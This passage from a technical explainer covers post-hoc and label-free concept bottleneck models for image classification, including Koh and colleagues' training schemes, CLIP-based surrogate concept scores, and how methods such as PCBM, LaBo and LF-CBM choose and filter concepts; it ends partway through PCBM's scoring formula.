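# Post-Hoc and Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models

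## Concept bottleneck models and the cost of concept labels

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that works in two stages. The first stage scores an image against a list of concepts with ordinary names, such as "black wing" or "hooked beak". The second stage predicts the image's class using only those scores. A person can therefore see which concepts a prediction is based on, correct a score that is clearly wrong, and recompute the prediction.

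*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name, but the idea was older. As early as 2009, classifiers for faces and animals predicted attributes first. Neural networks that go straight from pixels to answer soon beat them, and using readable concepts seemed to reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed that a modern network could keep the bottleneck with little or no loss of accuracy, provided that people labeled every training image with its concepts. Few image collections have such labels. Since 2022, newer methods have tried to avoid this requirement by building the bottleneck on top of an already trained network ("post-hoc") and by getting concept labels from somewhere other than people looking at each image ("label-free").

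### From image to concepts to class

Suppose the model has two concepts, "red belly" and "cone-shaped beak", and two classes, cardinal and crow. Given a photograph of a cardinal, the first stage scores red belly at 3 and cone-shaped beak at 2. The second stage has one weight for each pairing of a class with a concept. If the weights are 1 and 0.5 for cardinal and −1 and 0 for crow, the weighted sums are 4 for cardinal and −3 for crow, so the model outputs cardinal. If the first stage had wrongly scored red belly at −3, the sums would have been −2 for cardinal and 3 for crow. The model would then have output crow, and anyone looking at the two concept scores could have found the error.

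The final layer of a concept bottleneck model turns concept scores into a class. This layer is usually linear, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, because that makes its weights easy to read.

The first stage has two parts. A backbone, which is a neural network usually pretrained on a large image collection, turns the pixels into an embedding, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. The embedding holds a lot of information about the image, but the individual numbers have no names. A concept layer then maps the embedding to one score per concept. Koh and colleagues write g for the full mapping from an image x to its concept scores and f for the mapping from scores to class, so the prediction is f(g(x)). In their bird experiments, g was a backbone called Inception-v3 with a concept layer on the end, and f was a single linear layer.

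### Three ways to train the two stages

Each training example for such a model consists of an image x, its true concept labels c and its true class y. The loss L_C penalises wrong concept scores, and L_Y penalises wrong classes. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these two losses.

In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from images, and f learns to predict the class from the *true* concept labels. The two meet only when the finished model runs on a new image, at which point f has to cope with g's imperfect scores for the first time. Sequential training fits g in the same way but then fits f to the scores that g actually produces, so f can adjust to g's habitual errors. Joint training fits both at once, by minimising

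$$\sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

where i runs over the training images and j over the concepts. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much a wrong concept matters next to a wrong class. As λ goes to zero, the concept labels drop out and what remains is an ordinary classifier. As λ grows without limit, the concept loss alone settles g, and the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues picked λ on validation data, taking the value with the best class accuracy among models whose concept accuracy was still high. For birds that value was 0.01, which looks tiny, although it multiplies a sum over 112 concepts.

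Their bird photographs came from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), where the task is to name which of 200 species a photograph shows. The class errors on test images were as follows.

| Training | What the final layer learns from | Class error on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept labels | 0.240 |
| Sequential | Scores from a finished g | 0.243 |
| Joint | Scores from g while g is still changing | 0.199 |
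| Standard | No concept labels anywhere | 0.175 |

Independent and sequential training perform about equally here, given the variation between runs. Joint training closes about two thirds of the gap between the sequential model and the standard one, because the class loss also trains g and can push the concept scores towards whatever helps distinguish species. This leaves it unclear whether the scores still measure the concepts they are named after. Part of joint training's advantage also depends on passing raw scores to the final layer. When Koh and colleagues first converted the joint model's scores into probabilities between 0 and 1, its error rose to 0.224. They suspect that the conversion makes optimisation harder.

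The standard model in that comparison has the same narrow layer of 112 numbers as the others but does not use the concept labels. A version without the narrow layer scored 0.173, which is practically the same. The narrow layer therefore barely affected accuracy on CUB, and the loss of accuracy came from requiring each of the 112 numbers to match a named attribute.

On a second task, grading the severity of knee arthritis from x-rays, the joint and sequential bottlenecks instead did slightly better than the standard network, with a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a four-level scale. The ten concepts were features that radiologists use to assign the grade, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing. In the bird task, concepts such as feather colour and beak shape probably cover less of what distinguishes the 200 species.

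### What the bird labels cost

CUB is unusual in having concept labels. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) takes its vocabulary from an online tool for identifying birds. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, answered 28 questions about each of 11,788 photographs. One question, on belly colour, offered 15 choices. Treating each choice as a yes-or-no attribute gives 312 labels per photograph, or about 3.7 million in all.

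The labels were noisy. Each came from a single worker with no expertise in birds, and Koh and colleagues mention bellies that some workers marked red and others rufous. To reduce the noise, they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every crow photograph. They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species had after the vote, which reduced the number of attributes from 312 to 112.

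After the vote, any two photographs of the same species carry identical concept labels. The millions of answers shrink to a grid of 200 species by 112 attributes, 22,400 entries, and a training label describes the typical member of the species, whatever the bird in front of the camera looked like. Koh and colleagues accept this as an approximation that is mostly true, with exceptions where part of the bird is out of view or where sexes and ages differ in plumage. (The knee data had no such step: two x-rays with the same grade could have different concept labels.)

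For birds, labelling may take little work, since somebody with a field guide could fill in the 22,400 entries in a few days. This works because a bird's species largely determines what it looks like, which isn't true of most everyday categories. Some kitchens have a window in view and others don't, so a majority vote over kitchens can't identify which photographs show a window.

### Datasets without concept labels

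Apart from CUB, the experiments on post-hoc bottlenecks mostly use three collections, and people have labelled those only by class.

Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes two sets of 60,000 colour images, each image 32 pixels square. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as frog and truck, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, sorted into 20 broader groups. Places365 contains 1,803,460 training photographs of 365 kinds of scene, from bedrooms to rainforests (Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues, 2018, *Places*). The most widely used part of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 object classes. CUB has about 5,900 training photographs. Caltech warns that CUB's images overlap with ImageNet's, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet may already have trained on some of CUB's test pictures.

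Even one label per image was hard to collect for the large image datasets. Zhou and colleagues ran several rounds of crowdsourced checking to give each photograph a single scene name, and their database has no object labels. Each image in ImageNet's classification task also has only one true label, even if other objects are visible. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) judged in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that it was infeasible to mark the location of every object in more than a million images, let alone finer detail.

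The ImageNet model in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) has 4,505 concepts. Labelling every training image by hand for every concept would take about 5.8 billion yes-or-no judgements, roughly 1,600 times as many as CUB contains. The paper's Places365 model, with 2,202 concepts, would need about 4 billion, and its CIFAR-100 model, with 824, would need 41 million. Crowdworkers also can't supply every kind of label, since the concepts for a skin lesion or an x-ray require a clinician.

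Koh and colleagues name the need for concept labels as a drawback, but they also argue that the labels can reduce the number of images needed. On knee x-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data matched a standard network trained on all of it, and a doctor who is already looking at a scan can note a few more features with little extra effort. This argument suits medicine, where each new image may mean another procedure for a patient. It doesn't apply to someone who already has a million photographs and a working classifier and wants to know what the classifier relies on.

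### CLIP as a source of concept scores

Much of the solution to this problem relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that output vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images with accompanying text. For each batch, the training procedure computes the similarity between every image vector and every text vector, then adjusts both encoders so that each image's vector is more similar to the vector of its own text than to the others.

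Once trained, CLIP can score an image against any phrase. The image encoder turns the photograph into a vector, the text encoder does the same for a phrase such as "a red belly", and the score is the dot product of the two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results). When this score replaces the label a person would have given, it is called a surrogate concept label. Surrogate labels may not be accurate. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, credit CLIP with removing the annotation cost, but they also find that its score for "tail" responds to pictures that show only a cat's face.

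### The pipeline most later methods share

With the labels out of the way, there is no longer much reason to train the backbone. The usual recipe is to choose a set of concepts, build a concept layer on a frozen backbone (one whose weights no longer change), and then fit a final layer that predicts the class from the concept scores. If h(x) is the embedding of an image, the class scores are

$$W_F\,\big(W_c\,h(x)\big) + b$$

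where W_c is the concept layer, with one row per concept, W_F is the final layer, with one row per class, and b is a constant for each class. Two linear layers in a row amount to a single linear layer, so a bottleneck of this form can't represent any classifier that an ordinary linear layer on the same embedding couldn't. What it adds is a set of named quantities halfway, and those are worth having only to the extent that the names are right.

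Later work followed three methods from 2022 and 2023, which differ mainly in where W_c comes from. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) introduced PCBM, which gives each concept a direction in embedding space and scores an image by how far its embedding lies along that direction. The directions come either from a small auxiliary set of images with concept labels or from CLIP's text encoder. With the auxiliary set, a PCBM can classify CIFAR images even though CIFAR has no concept labels. On CUB, where the two could be compared directly, the original concept bottleneck model needed twenty times as many annotations to reach similar accuracy.

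In November 2022, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues introduced LaBo in *Language in a Bottle*. They had the language model GPT-3 write descriptions of each class, selected concepts from them, and used CLIP's dot products directly as concept scores, so that only the final layer needs training. Oikarinen and colleagues' LF-CBM also gets its concepts from GPT-3, but it trains the concept layer to imitate CLIP's scores on the training images. This lets LF-CBM work with any backbone, whereas PCBM with text concepts and LaBo both need CLIP's own image encoder, because CLIP's text vectors can't be used directly in another network's embedding space. Both LaBo and LF-CBM were tested on ImageNet. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had left open whether bottlenecks of human-made concepts could work at that scale.

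All three fix the concept set before training the final layer, so a user who wants a different set has to train again. *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) aims to remove this limitation.

"Label-free" means free of *concept* labels, but the methods still use class labels. Oikarinen and colleagues fit their final layer to the true class of every training image, as an ordinary classifier would, and so do the other two groups. PCBM with CLIP concepts is label-free in the same sense, and Oikarinen and colleagues list it that way in their comparison. In the later *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) convert a frozen classifier into a bottleneck and derive the final layer without supervision, though the classifier they start from will ordinarily have learned from class labels.

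## How concepts are chosen by name

CUB comes with a vocabulary of attributes, but CIFAR, Places365 and ImageNet don't, so anyone who builds a bottleneck for them must also write the concept set. If no concept in the set separates a lemon from an orange, the model can't explain the difference, and if each score measures only the concept it is named for, the model can't tell the two apart either.

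### Labelled pictures and a knowledge graph

PCBM has two sources of concepts. One is a bank of 170 concepts that Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) built in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* to explain individual errors, such as a classifier mistaking a zebra for an African hunting dog because the stripes were faint. The bank covers objects (mirror, person), settings (street, snow), textures (stripes, metal) and image qualities (blurriness, greenness). Many of the concepts come from Broden, a collection of images labeled with visual concepts. Each concept has some example images that show it and others that don't, and a simple classifier learns to separate the two groups by their embeddings. Abid and colleagues tested these classifiers on held-out images and dropped the two concepts whose classifiers were less than 70% accurate.

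Yuksekgonul and colleagues reused the bank for CIFAR, with 50 pairs of images per concept, none of them from CIFAR. Nobody had written the list with CIFAR's classes in mind, which is a weakness on CIFAR-100, where maple and oak are separate classes. The researchers suspect that the bank is too coarse to distinguish such similar classes.

The example images are also a weak point. *CoProNN* (2024) found that Broden's pictures for "striped" showed animals, such as tigers and fish, while those for "dotted" and "chequered" showed clothing and materials or were made in a drawing program. A classifier trained on such pictures may learn to tell animals from fabric as much as stripes from dots. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) similarly object that swapping the example images changes a concept's vector even though the network under study stays the same.

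PCBM's other source of concepts is ConceptNet, a public graph of general knowledge in which named relations link words and phrases. This source needs no example images, since CLIP's text encoder supplies the vectors. For each class name, Yuksekgonul and colleagues collect every phrase linked to it by one of five relations: hasA (a cat has whiskers), isA (a dog is a canine), partOf (a bumper is part of a truck), HasProperty and MadeOf. This yields 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, 527 for CIFAR-100, and 822 for 20 object classes from COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes.

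### Three questions for GPT-3

For LF-CBM, Oikarinen and colleagues ask GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising a class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. Each prompt contains two worked examples so that GPT-3 copies their format. One example lists "bright orange color" and "a long, flowing tail" for a goldfish. For "scuba diver", GPT-3's answers include "a wet suit", "flippers" and "a diving tank". The researchers run every prompt twice because the output varies, and they pool the answers for all the classes. For CUB they use only the prompt about important features, so the CUB model has only 211 concepts.

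The pooled list is untidy, and five filters reduce it. Oikarinen and colleagues follow one CIFAR-10 list of 177 concepts through all five.

| Filter | A concept goes if | Concepts left | Some that went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | It has more than 30 characters | 174 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" |
| Class names | Its similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85 | 164 | "a plane", "vehicle", "truck driver" |
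| Duplicates | Its similarity to a concept already on the list exceeds 0.9 | 154 | "the ocean", "a street", "a strong engine" |
| Presence | CLIP's average score on its five best training images is below 0.25 | 147 | "legs", "passengers", "a mechanic" |
| Learnability | The trained concept layer matches CLIP's scores with a similarity below 0.45 | 142 | "a wheel", "a house", "a coffee mug" |

The filters for class names and duplicates use cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two text vectors after both are scaled to length one. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The measure combines CLIP's text encoder with a second encoder trained on sentences alone. Only the presence cut-off changes with the dataset, because CLIP gives low scores to CIFAR's tiny images and the five best scores tend to be higher in larger collections. The cut-off is 0.25 for both CIFAR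 sets, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for Places365 and ImageNet. The learnability filter can run only once the concept layer exists, because it compares that layer's outputs with CLIP's scores on validation images.

Oikarinen and colleagues chose the cut-offs mainly by trial and error, and some of the deletions are odd. The filters removed "vehicle" because it is close to "automobile", and "animal" because it is close to "dog", although the third prompt was written to elicit such superclasses. They also removed "a strong engine" as a duplicate of "an engine", which lost the adjective. "Legs" failed the presence test even though the dataset contains many horses, deer and dogs. The test evidently measures what CLIP responds to in an image 32 pixels wide rather than what the image contains.

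Running the procedure again gives a different list. The 142 concepts above come from a fresh set of GPT-3 answers, whereas the CIFAR-10 model in the paper's main results has 128. On ImageNet, a second run produced 4,380 concepts, over a hundred fewer than the first, and accuracy was almost the same (71.89% against 71.95%). The explanations changed more. For one photograph, both models relied on "wipes" and "toiletries", but the contributions of these concepts differed. In general, the concepts and weights behind a decision could differ considerably, so a user could get different reasons for the same prediction from two almost equally accurate models.

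### Do the filters matter?

The filters have little effect on accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues designed them to make the model readable and reduce the compute needed to train it, and expected them to lower accuracy slightly. The CIFAR-10 model scored 86.26% with all five filters and 86.56% with none. When one filter was switched off at a time, accuracy ranged from 86.33% to 86.74%, and was highest without the filter that removes concepts close to class names.

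On ImageNet, removing any one filter other than the duplicate filter left accuracy within 0.04 points of the original 71.89%. Removing the duplicate filter increased the number of concepts from 4,380 to 6,515 and lowered accuracy to 70.90%, perhaps because so many inputs made optimisation harder. No ImageNet model could be trained without any filters, because the 9,087 concepts needed more memory than was available.

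Filtering the concepts makes the model easier to interpret. In the unfiltered CIFAR-10 model, the three largest weights for the class "automobile" are on the concepts "cars", "car" and "a car", which don't explain why an image is classified as an automobile. "A bed" also has a small positive weight, though CIFAR-10 has no beds. With the filters on, the largest weights are on "four wheels" and "a steering wheel".

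Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions*, argue that a better way of using the concepts makes filters unnecessary. Their model picks concepts one at a time, each time choosing the one whose score should most reduce uncertainty about the class, given the scores so far. It stops when its prediction is confident enough. A synonym of a concept already used adds no information, so the selection rule does not favor it. The same is true of a concept absent from every image, if its score is the same for all of them. CLIP's scores vary between images even when the concept is absent, so the rule excludes absent concepts only roughly.

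Their argument about class names is less convincing. Suppose there are N equally likely birds and the question is "Is it a blue jay?" The uncertainty beforehand is log N. A "yes" removes all of it but has a probability of only 1/N, and a "no" leaves N − 1 birds. The expected gain is

$$\log N - \Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\log(N-1)$$

With 200 bird classes, asking whether an image belongs to one particular class gains about 0.05 bits, whereas a question that splits the classes in half gains a full bit. So the model won't begin with a class name. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, however, the gain is 0.47 bits. And once earlier answers have narrowed the 200 birds to two equally likely ones, "Is it a blue jay?" gains a full bit, the most any yes-or-no question can. A class name could therefore still decide the prediction at the last step.

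Chan and colleagues also compared the two methods on unfiltered concept lists. On CIFAR-10, their model reached about 95% with 25 concepts, while LF-CBM needed 80 concepts to reach 92%. On CUB, their model reached 65% with 50 concepts, and LF-CBM failed to generalise. Their predictor is a neural network while LF-CBM's is linear, so the gap isn't all due to how the two methods handle surplus concepts. Still, the CUB result is a reason for caution about the ablation by Oikarinen and colleagues, which covered only CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

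### ConceptNet in place of GPT-3

Oikarinen and colleagues also kept the filters and changed the source, building LF-CBM's initial list from ConceptNet as PCBM does.

| Source of the list | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 86.40% | 65.13% | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
| ConceptNet | 86.30% | 63.62% | 2.19% | 42.49% | 71.52% |

Replacing GPT-3 with ConceptNet lowers accuracy by 0.1 to 1.5 points on every dataset except CUB. On CUB, which has 200 bird species, accuracy falls to little above the 0.5% expected from guessing. ConceptNet works well for common single words, but bird species rarely have such names. Class names with several words were looked up one word at a time, so "great white shark" became "great", "white" and "shark". This doesn't help with a bird like the Groove-billed Ani, because ConceptNet has nothing useful for so specific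 a name. GPT-3 can describe the bird because its training text included enough about birds.

ImageNet is more surprising, because many of its class names also have several words. For "great white shark", the list must contain many concepts that ConceptNet links to "great" or "white" but that have nothing to do with sharks. Yet accuracy drops by less than half a point, probably because the pooled list for 1,000 classes is long enough to still give the final layer enough useful scores. Yang and colleagues had criticized PCBM on the grounds that knowledge graphs cover too little for either ImageNet or fine-grained classes. They were right about birds, but their objection doesn't hold for ImageNet accuracy.

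### LaBo: many candidates and a score for choosing among them

LaBo starts from far more text. Yang and colleagues give GPT-3 five prompts per class, which ask what the class looks like and about its appearance, colour, pattern and shape. They collect 500 sentences for each class at a cost of about 20 cents. T5, a smaller language model that they trained on 500 sentences split by hand, then cuts the collected sentences into short concepts. For example, it should extract "brown" and "white chest" from "The hen is brown and has a white chest".

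A string search then removes class names. It replaces the class name in "leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow" with "flower", and it deletes the concept "a cake made of carrot" for the class "carrot cake". This search is cruder than LF-CBM's similarity test, since it would miss that "a plane" is another name for the class "airplane".

From the remaining candidates for a class y, written S_y, LaBo keeps a subset C_y of k concepts. The default k is 50, which makes 50,000 concepts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, eleven times as many as LF-CBM has. LaBo looks for the subset with the highest value of

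$$F(C_y) = \alpha \sum_{c \in C_y} D(c) \;+\; \beta \sum_{s \in S_y} \max_{c \in C_y} \phi(s, c)$$

where α and β are weights that Yang and colleagues tune for each dataset.

D(c) measures how well a concept discriminates between classes. To compute it, they average CLIP's score for the concept over the training images of each class and divide by the sum over all classes. The result is a share p(y′) for every class y′, and the shares add up to one. Then

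$$D(c) = \sum_{y'} p(y') \log p(y')$$

D is zero if one class has the entire share and falls to −log N if all N classes have equal shares. "Red belly" should therefore get a higher D than "two wings", which fits every bird.

The other sum measures coverage, which is high when every candidate is similar to some concept in the subset. For each candidate, including those LaBo leaves out, it adds the candidate's similarity to the nearest concept LaBo keeps. The function φ computes this as the cosine similarity between the two concepts' text vectors. Without this term, LaBo could fill all 50 places for the cardinal with different ways of saying "red".

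Trying every subset is out of the question, since there are too many ways to choose 50 concepts from several hundred. LaBo instead builds the subset greedily, adding whichever concept raises F the most at each step. This works well because F has diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. If a set A lies inside a larger set B, and v is a concept in neither, then

$$F(A \cup \{v\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B \cup \{v\}) - F(B)$$

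The more concepts there are already, the less a new one adds. A new concept improves coverage only for candidates that it resembles more closely than anything in the set so far does, and a larger set leaves fewer of those. Its D is the same whenever it enters. For functions with this property that also never decrease as the set grows, a classic theorem guarantees that the greedy choice reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. (D is never positive, so a new concept can in fact lower F. But since every class gets the same number k, adding log N to each D changes no choice and makes the theorem apply.)

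An example with invented numbers illustrates the two terms. The classes are cardinal and crow, and LaBo must keep two of the cardinal's four candidate concepts. Both α and β are 1. The cardinal's share is 90% for "red belly" and "red chest", 80% for "black mask" and 50% for "two wings". The similarity is 0.9 between "red belly" and "red chest", 0.2 between "black mask" and either "red chest" or "two wings", and 0.3 for every other pair. Each concept has a similarity of 1 to itself.

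| Concept | D | Coverage if chosen first | F if chosen first | Coverage added after "red belly" | Change in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red belly | −0.33 | 2.5 | 2.17 | | |
| Red chest | −0.33 | 2.4 | 2.07 | 0.1 | −0.23 |
| Black mask | −0.50 | 1.7 | 1.20 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| Two wings | −0.69 | 1.8 | 1.11 | 0.7 | 0.01 |

"Red belly" is chosen in the first round. "Red chest" is a close second in that round but ranks last in the next, because "red belly" already covers nearly everything it would cover. "Black mask" and "two wings" now add equal coverage, and "black mask" is chosen because it is more informative about which bird this is.

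Yang and colleagues compared this selection with simpler rules on 11 datasets. With one training image per class, the full score gave an average accuracy of 63.0%, compared with 59.2% for concepts picked at random. Picking the concepts that CLIP scores highest for each class gave only 54.6%, presumably because such concepts repeat one another or fit other classes just as well. With all the training images, the full score gave 85.7% and random selection 85.1%.

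However, CLIP matched the concepts LaBo selected to images less accurately than it matched randomly chosen ones. Annotators looked at the ten images with the highest CLIP score for each concept and marked the ones it described. Averaged over the 11 datasets, they marked 22.5% of the images for randomly chosen concepts and 14.1% for concepts chosen by LaBo's score. Selecting for discriminability favours specific phrases, which Yang and colleagues suggest are harder for CLIP to match to images.

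Two features distinguish LaBo's final layer. Its weights pass through a softmax, which makes them all positive, so a concept never subtracts from a class's score. The weight between a concept and a class also starts higher if LaBo selected the concept for that class. The classifier therefore begins training with information from GPT-3's text, which helps most when there are few training images.

The source of the text matters little when there are many training images. With all of ImageNet's training data, accuracy was 83.97% using concepts from GPT-3, 84.07% using Wikipedia and 83.93% using the dictionary WordNet. A version of GPT-3 with about a sixtieth of the parameters did as well as the largest one, but the largest was eight points ahead with one image per class. Accuracy on a large dataset is therefore poor evidence that a concept list is good. Yang and colleagues found that the vectors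 of the Wikipedia and WordNet concepts overlap more with those of the class names, and they think this is why human-written text does well on accuracy even though annotators rate it lower.

### Concepts that a photograph can't show

GPT-3 answers from text, and people write many things about an object that a picture of it doesn't show. One of LaBo's top three concepts for the arctic tern is that it breeds in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia, and one for a kind of skin lesion is "generally not painful". Annotators judged 4.8% of LaBo's highest-weighted concepts to be non-visual, and Yang and colleagues say that GPT-3's knowledge of flowers is largely non-visual. LF-CBM's filters also let through non-visual concepts, such as "good acoustics" in its Places365 model.

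CLIP scores these phrases as it does any other, but it is unclear what the scores measure. A phrase about breeding in Greenland fits few birds, and web pages that contain it may well have photographs of arctic terns, so its score could act as a substitute for the class name. The presence filter would not remove such a concept, since it checks only that CLIP gives some images a high score for it.

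GPT-3 is given only the name of a class, not its images, so a misleading name can lead to wrong concepts. The Bishop of Llandaff is a dahlia, but GPT-3 described a clergyman until Yang and colleagues added the word "flower" to the prompt. Two of LaBo's top concepts for the horned lark mention horns on the head, although the bird's "horns" are small tufts of feathers. Even a correct description covers the typical member of a class, as the majority vote did on CUB, and may miss how the photographs in the dataset vary.

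A more careful prompt helps somewhat. Chan and colleagues ask GPT-3 for "useful visual attributes (and their values)" and, for specialised datasets, state the kind of object, such as a bird or a scene. They turn an answer like "Size: Medium" into the concept "medium size". On CUB this gave 518 concepts. After 96 concepts, their model was about 7 points more accurate with this list than with the dataset's own 312 attributes, when CLIP scored both.

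People can also check the list. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that automatic lists may work best together with a human expert. For some datasets, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses concepts that the newer GPT-4o generated from a simpler prompt and people then pruned by hand.

### Concepts at two levels

Two methods from 2026 build the list differently. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, still start from class names but use one list for the classes and another for broader categories. They use GPT-4 to sort ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 categories such as "dog", CUB's 200 species into 70 and Places365's 365 scenes into nine. CIFAR-100 already comes with 20 groups. They then ask GPT-4 LF-CBM's first two questions about each category and pass the answers through the filters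 for length, class names and presence. This adds 366 broad concepts for ImageNet and 559 for CUB. For the specific classes, they reuse LF-CBM's lists.

The two-level limit is meant to exclude categories like "animal", which would bring in concepts such as "alive" or "breathes" that are hard to find in an image.

Each level has its own concept layer and its own final layer, so users can see which concepts led to "dog" and which further concepts led to "Tibetan mastiff". Two extra losses keep the levels consistent. One penalises differences between heat maps of the image regions that affect each concept layer. The other penalises contradictory predictions, such as "cat" at the broad level and "golden retriever" at the specific one.

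Xie and colleagues' two-level model reached a specific-class accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet, against 72.0% for LF-CBM with the same backbone. The gain comes from the extra losses that train the levels to agree, since without them the model also scored 72.0%. A longer concept list doesn't explain the gain, because LF-CBM improved by only 0.14 points when given as many concepts as the two levels have together. In a user study with 50 people and 35 ImageNet images, participants also rated the two-level explanations higher for helping people understand the prediction, at 3.4 out of 5 against 2.9.

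### Concepts from captions

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) start from the images instead. For most datasets, Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text, writes five captions per image. Its prompt contains a checklist of attributes such as colour, shape and texture, and discourages it from naming the object. A program then replaces any remaining class or group names with a neutral phrase like "the object". A text classifier learns to predict the class from the captions alone.

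The method extracts concepts from this classifier after training. For each training image that the classifier labels correctly, the method finds phrases in the captions that seem to affect the result, deletes each one in turn, and records how far the score of the correct class drops. It then groups phrases with similar meanings into clusters, chooses one phrase to represent each cluster, and ranks the clusters by their total drop in score, largest first. Because every concept is a phrase that the captioning model wrote about some image of the class, a feature missing from the captions can't become a concept.

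To test the list separately from the rest of the method, Cagliyan and colleagues used it in VLG-CBM, a 2024 bottleneck that gets its concept labels from an object detector. It replaced VLG-CBM's own list, which came from a language model. With an average of five nonzero final-layer weights per class, accuracy rose from 88.55% to 88.87% on CIFAR-10, from 65.73% to 66.13% on CIFAR-100 and from 75.79% to 76.25% on CUB. These gains are small, consistent with the earlier ablations, in which accuracy depended little on the list. GPT-3.5 rated 92% of the caption concepts for CUB as associated with their classes, compared with 86% of VLG-CBM's.

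The complete caption model replaces the image classifier with a captioner and a text classifier, so it isn't a post-hoc bottleneck and can't explain an existing backbone. However, a bottleneck built on such a backbone can use the model's concept list.

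## PCBM: scoring concepts by projection onto concept vectors

PCBM represents each concept by a vector in embedding space, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues get either from example images or from CLIP's text encoder.

### Concept vectors from example images

With example images, a linear support vector machine (SVM) separates the embeddings of the 50 images that show a concept, such as stripes, from those of the 50 that don't. It places a flat boundary where the gap between the two groups is widest. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it, and points toward the side with stripes. Kim and co-workers used CAVs before PCBM, in 2018, to interpret already trained networks.

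This version still needs concept labels, but far fewer. Learning the vectors for the 170 CIFAR concepts takes at most 17,000 labels, whereas labelling all 50,000 CIFAR training images for the same concepts would take 8.5 million. The labelled examples usually come from another dataset. For instance, the examples for eight concepts used in diagnosing skin lesions come from Derm7pt, a collection of labelled skin images. CUB's concept vectors, however, come from its own training photographs.

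A linear classifier can find a concept only if the backbone's embedding already separates images that contain the concept from images that don't. Koh and colleagues had tested this on networks trained without concepts. On CUB, linear classifiers on the network's features got 9% of the concept labels wrong, compared with 3% for a trained bottleneck. On knee x-rays, the classifiers' predictions had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true concept values, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck. They also objected to reading concepts from a finished network because nobody knew how to change one concept inside it and see the effect on the prediction. PCBM removes this difficulty by computing the class from the concept scores alone.

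An SVM finds the direction that best separates its examples, which may differ from the direction in which the concept moves an embedding. Suppose an embedding has two entries. Stripes add 1 to the first, and the picture's brightness adds the same random amount to both. Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the brightness, so the best boundary has a normal along (1, −1). This is 45 degrees away from (1, 0), the direction in which stripes move the embedding.

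*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows this kind of divergence on simulated two-dimensional data, and *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) warns that maximising separation picks up noise and unrelated features. Both favour a "pattern" CAV, which is fitted by predicting the embeddings from the concept labels rather than the labels from the embeddings. With binary labels, it points from the average embedding without the concept to the average embedding with it. In the example, that direction is (1, 0).

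It isn't obvious that PCBM should switch, because it only needs a score that tracks the concept. In the example, a score along (1, −1) ignores brightness, while a score along (1, 0) rises and falls with it. But the SVM's advantage depends on brightness having the same effect in the new images, which may not hold when PCBM applies vectors learned from Broden's images to CIFAR's 32-pixel ones.

### Concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder

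When the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, PCBM can replace the CAV for "stripes" with the CLIP text encoder's vector for the word, so no one has to label images for stripes.

PCBM is label-free only when it uses CLIP's text vectors as concept vectors. This version works only with CLIP as the backbone, because the text vectors don't fit another network's embedding space. Sammani and colleagues describe the same restriction for other bottlenecks that use similarities in CLIP's space directly as concept scores. With CAVs, PCBM can use any backbone.

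CLIP must also have learned to match the phrase to the right images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues consider it reliable for everyday concepts such as "red" and "thorns", but less so for specialised ones such as "blue whitish veil", a sign of melanoma. On CIFAR-100, the text version was 8 points more accurate than the version with labelled examples, but it also used about three times as many concepts, all chosen for CIFAR-100's classes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that text gives better vectors for the same concepts.

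### The score

Once PCBM has a vector c_i for each concept, the score of an image x on concept i is

$$s_i(x) = \frac{\langle h(x),\, c_i \rangle}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}$$

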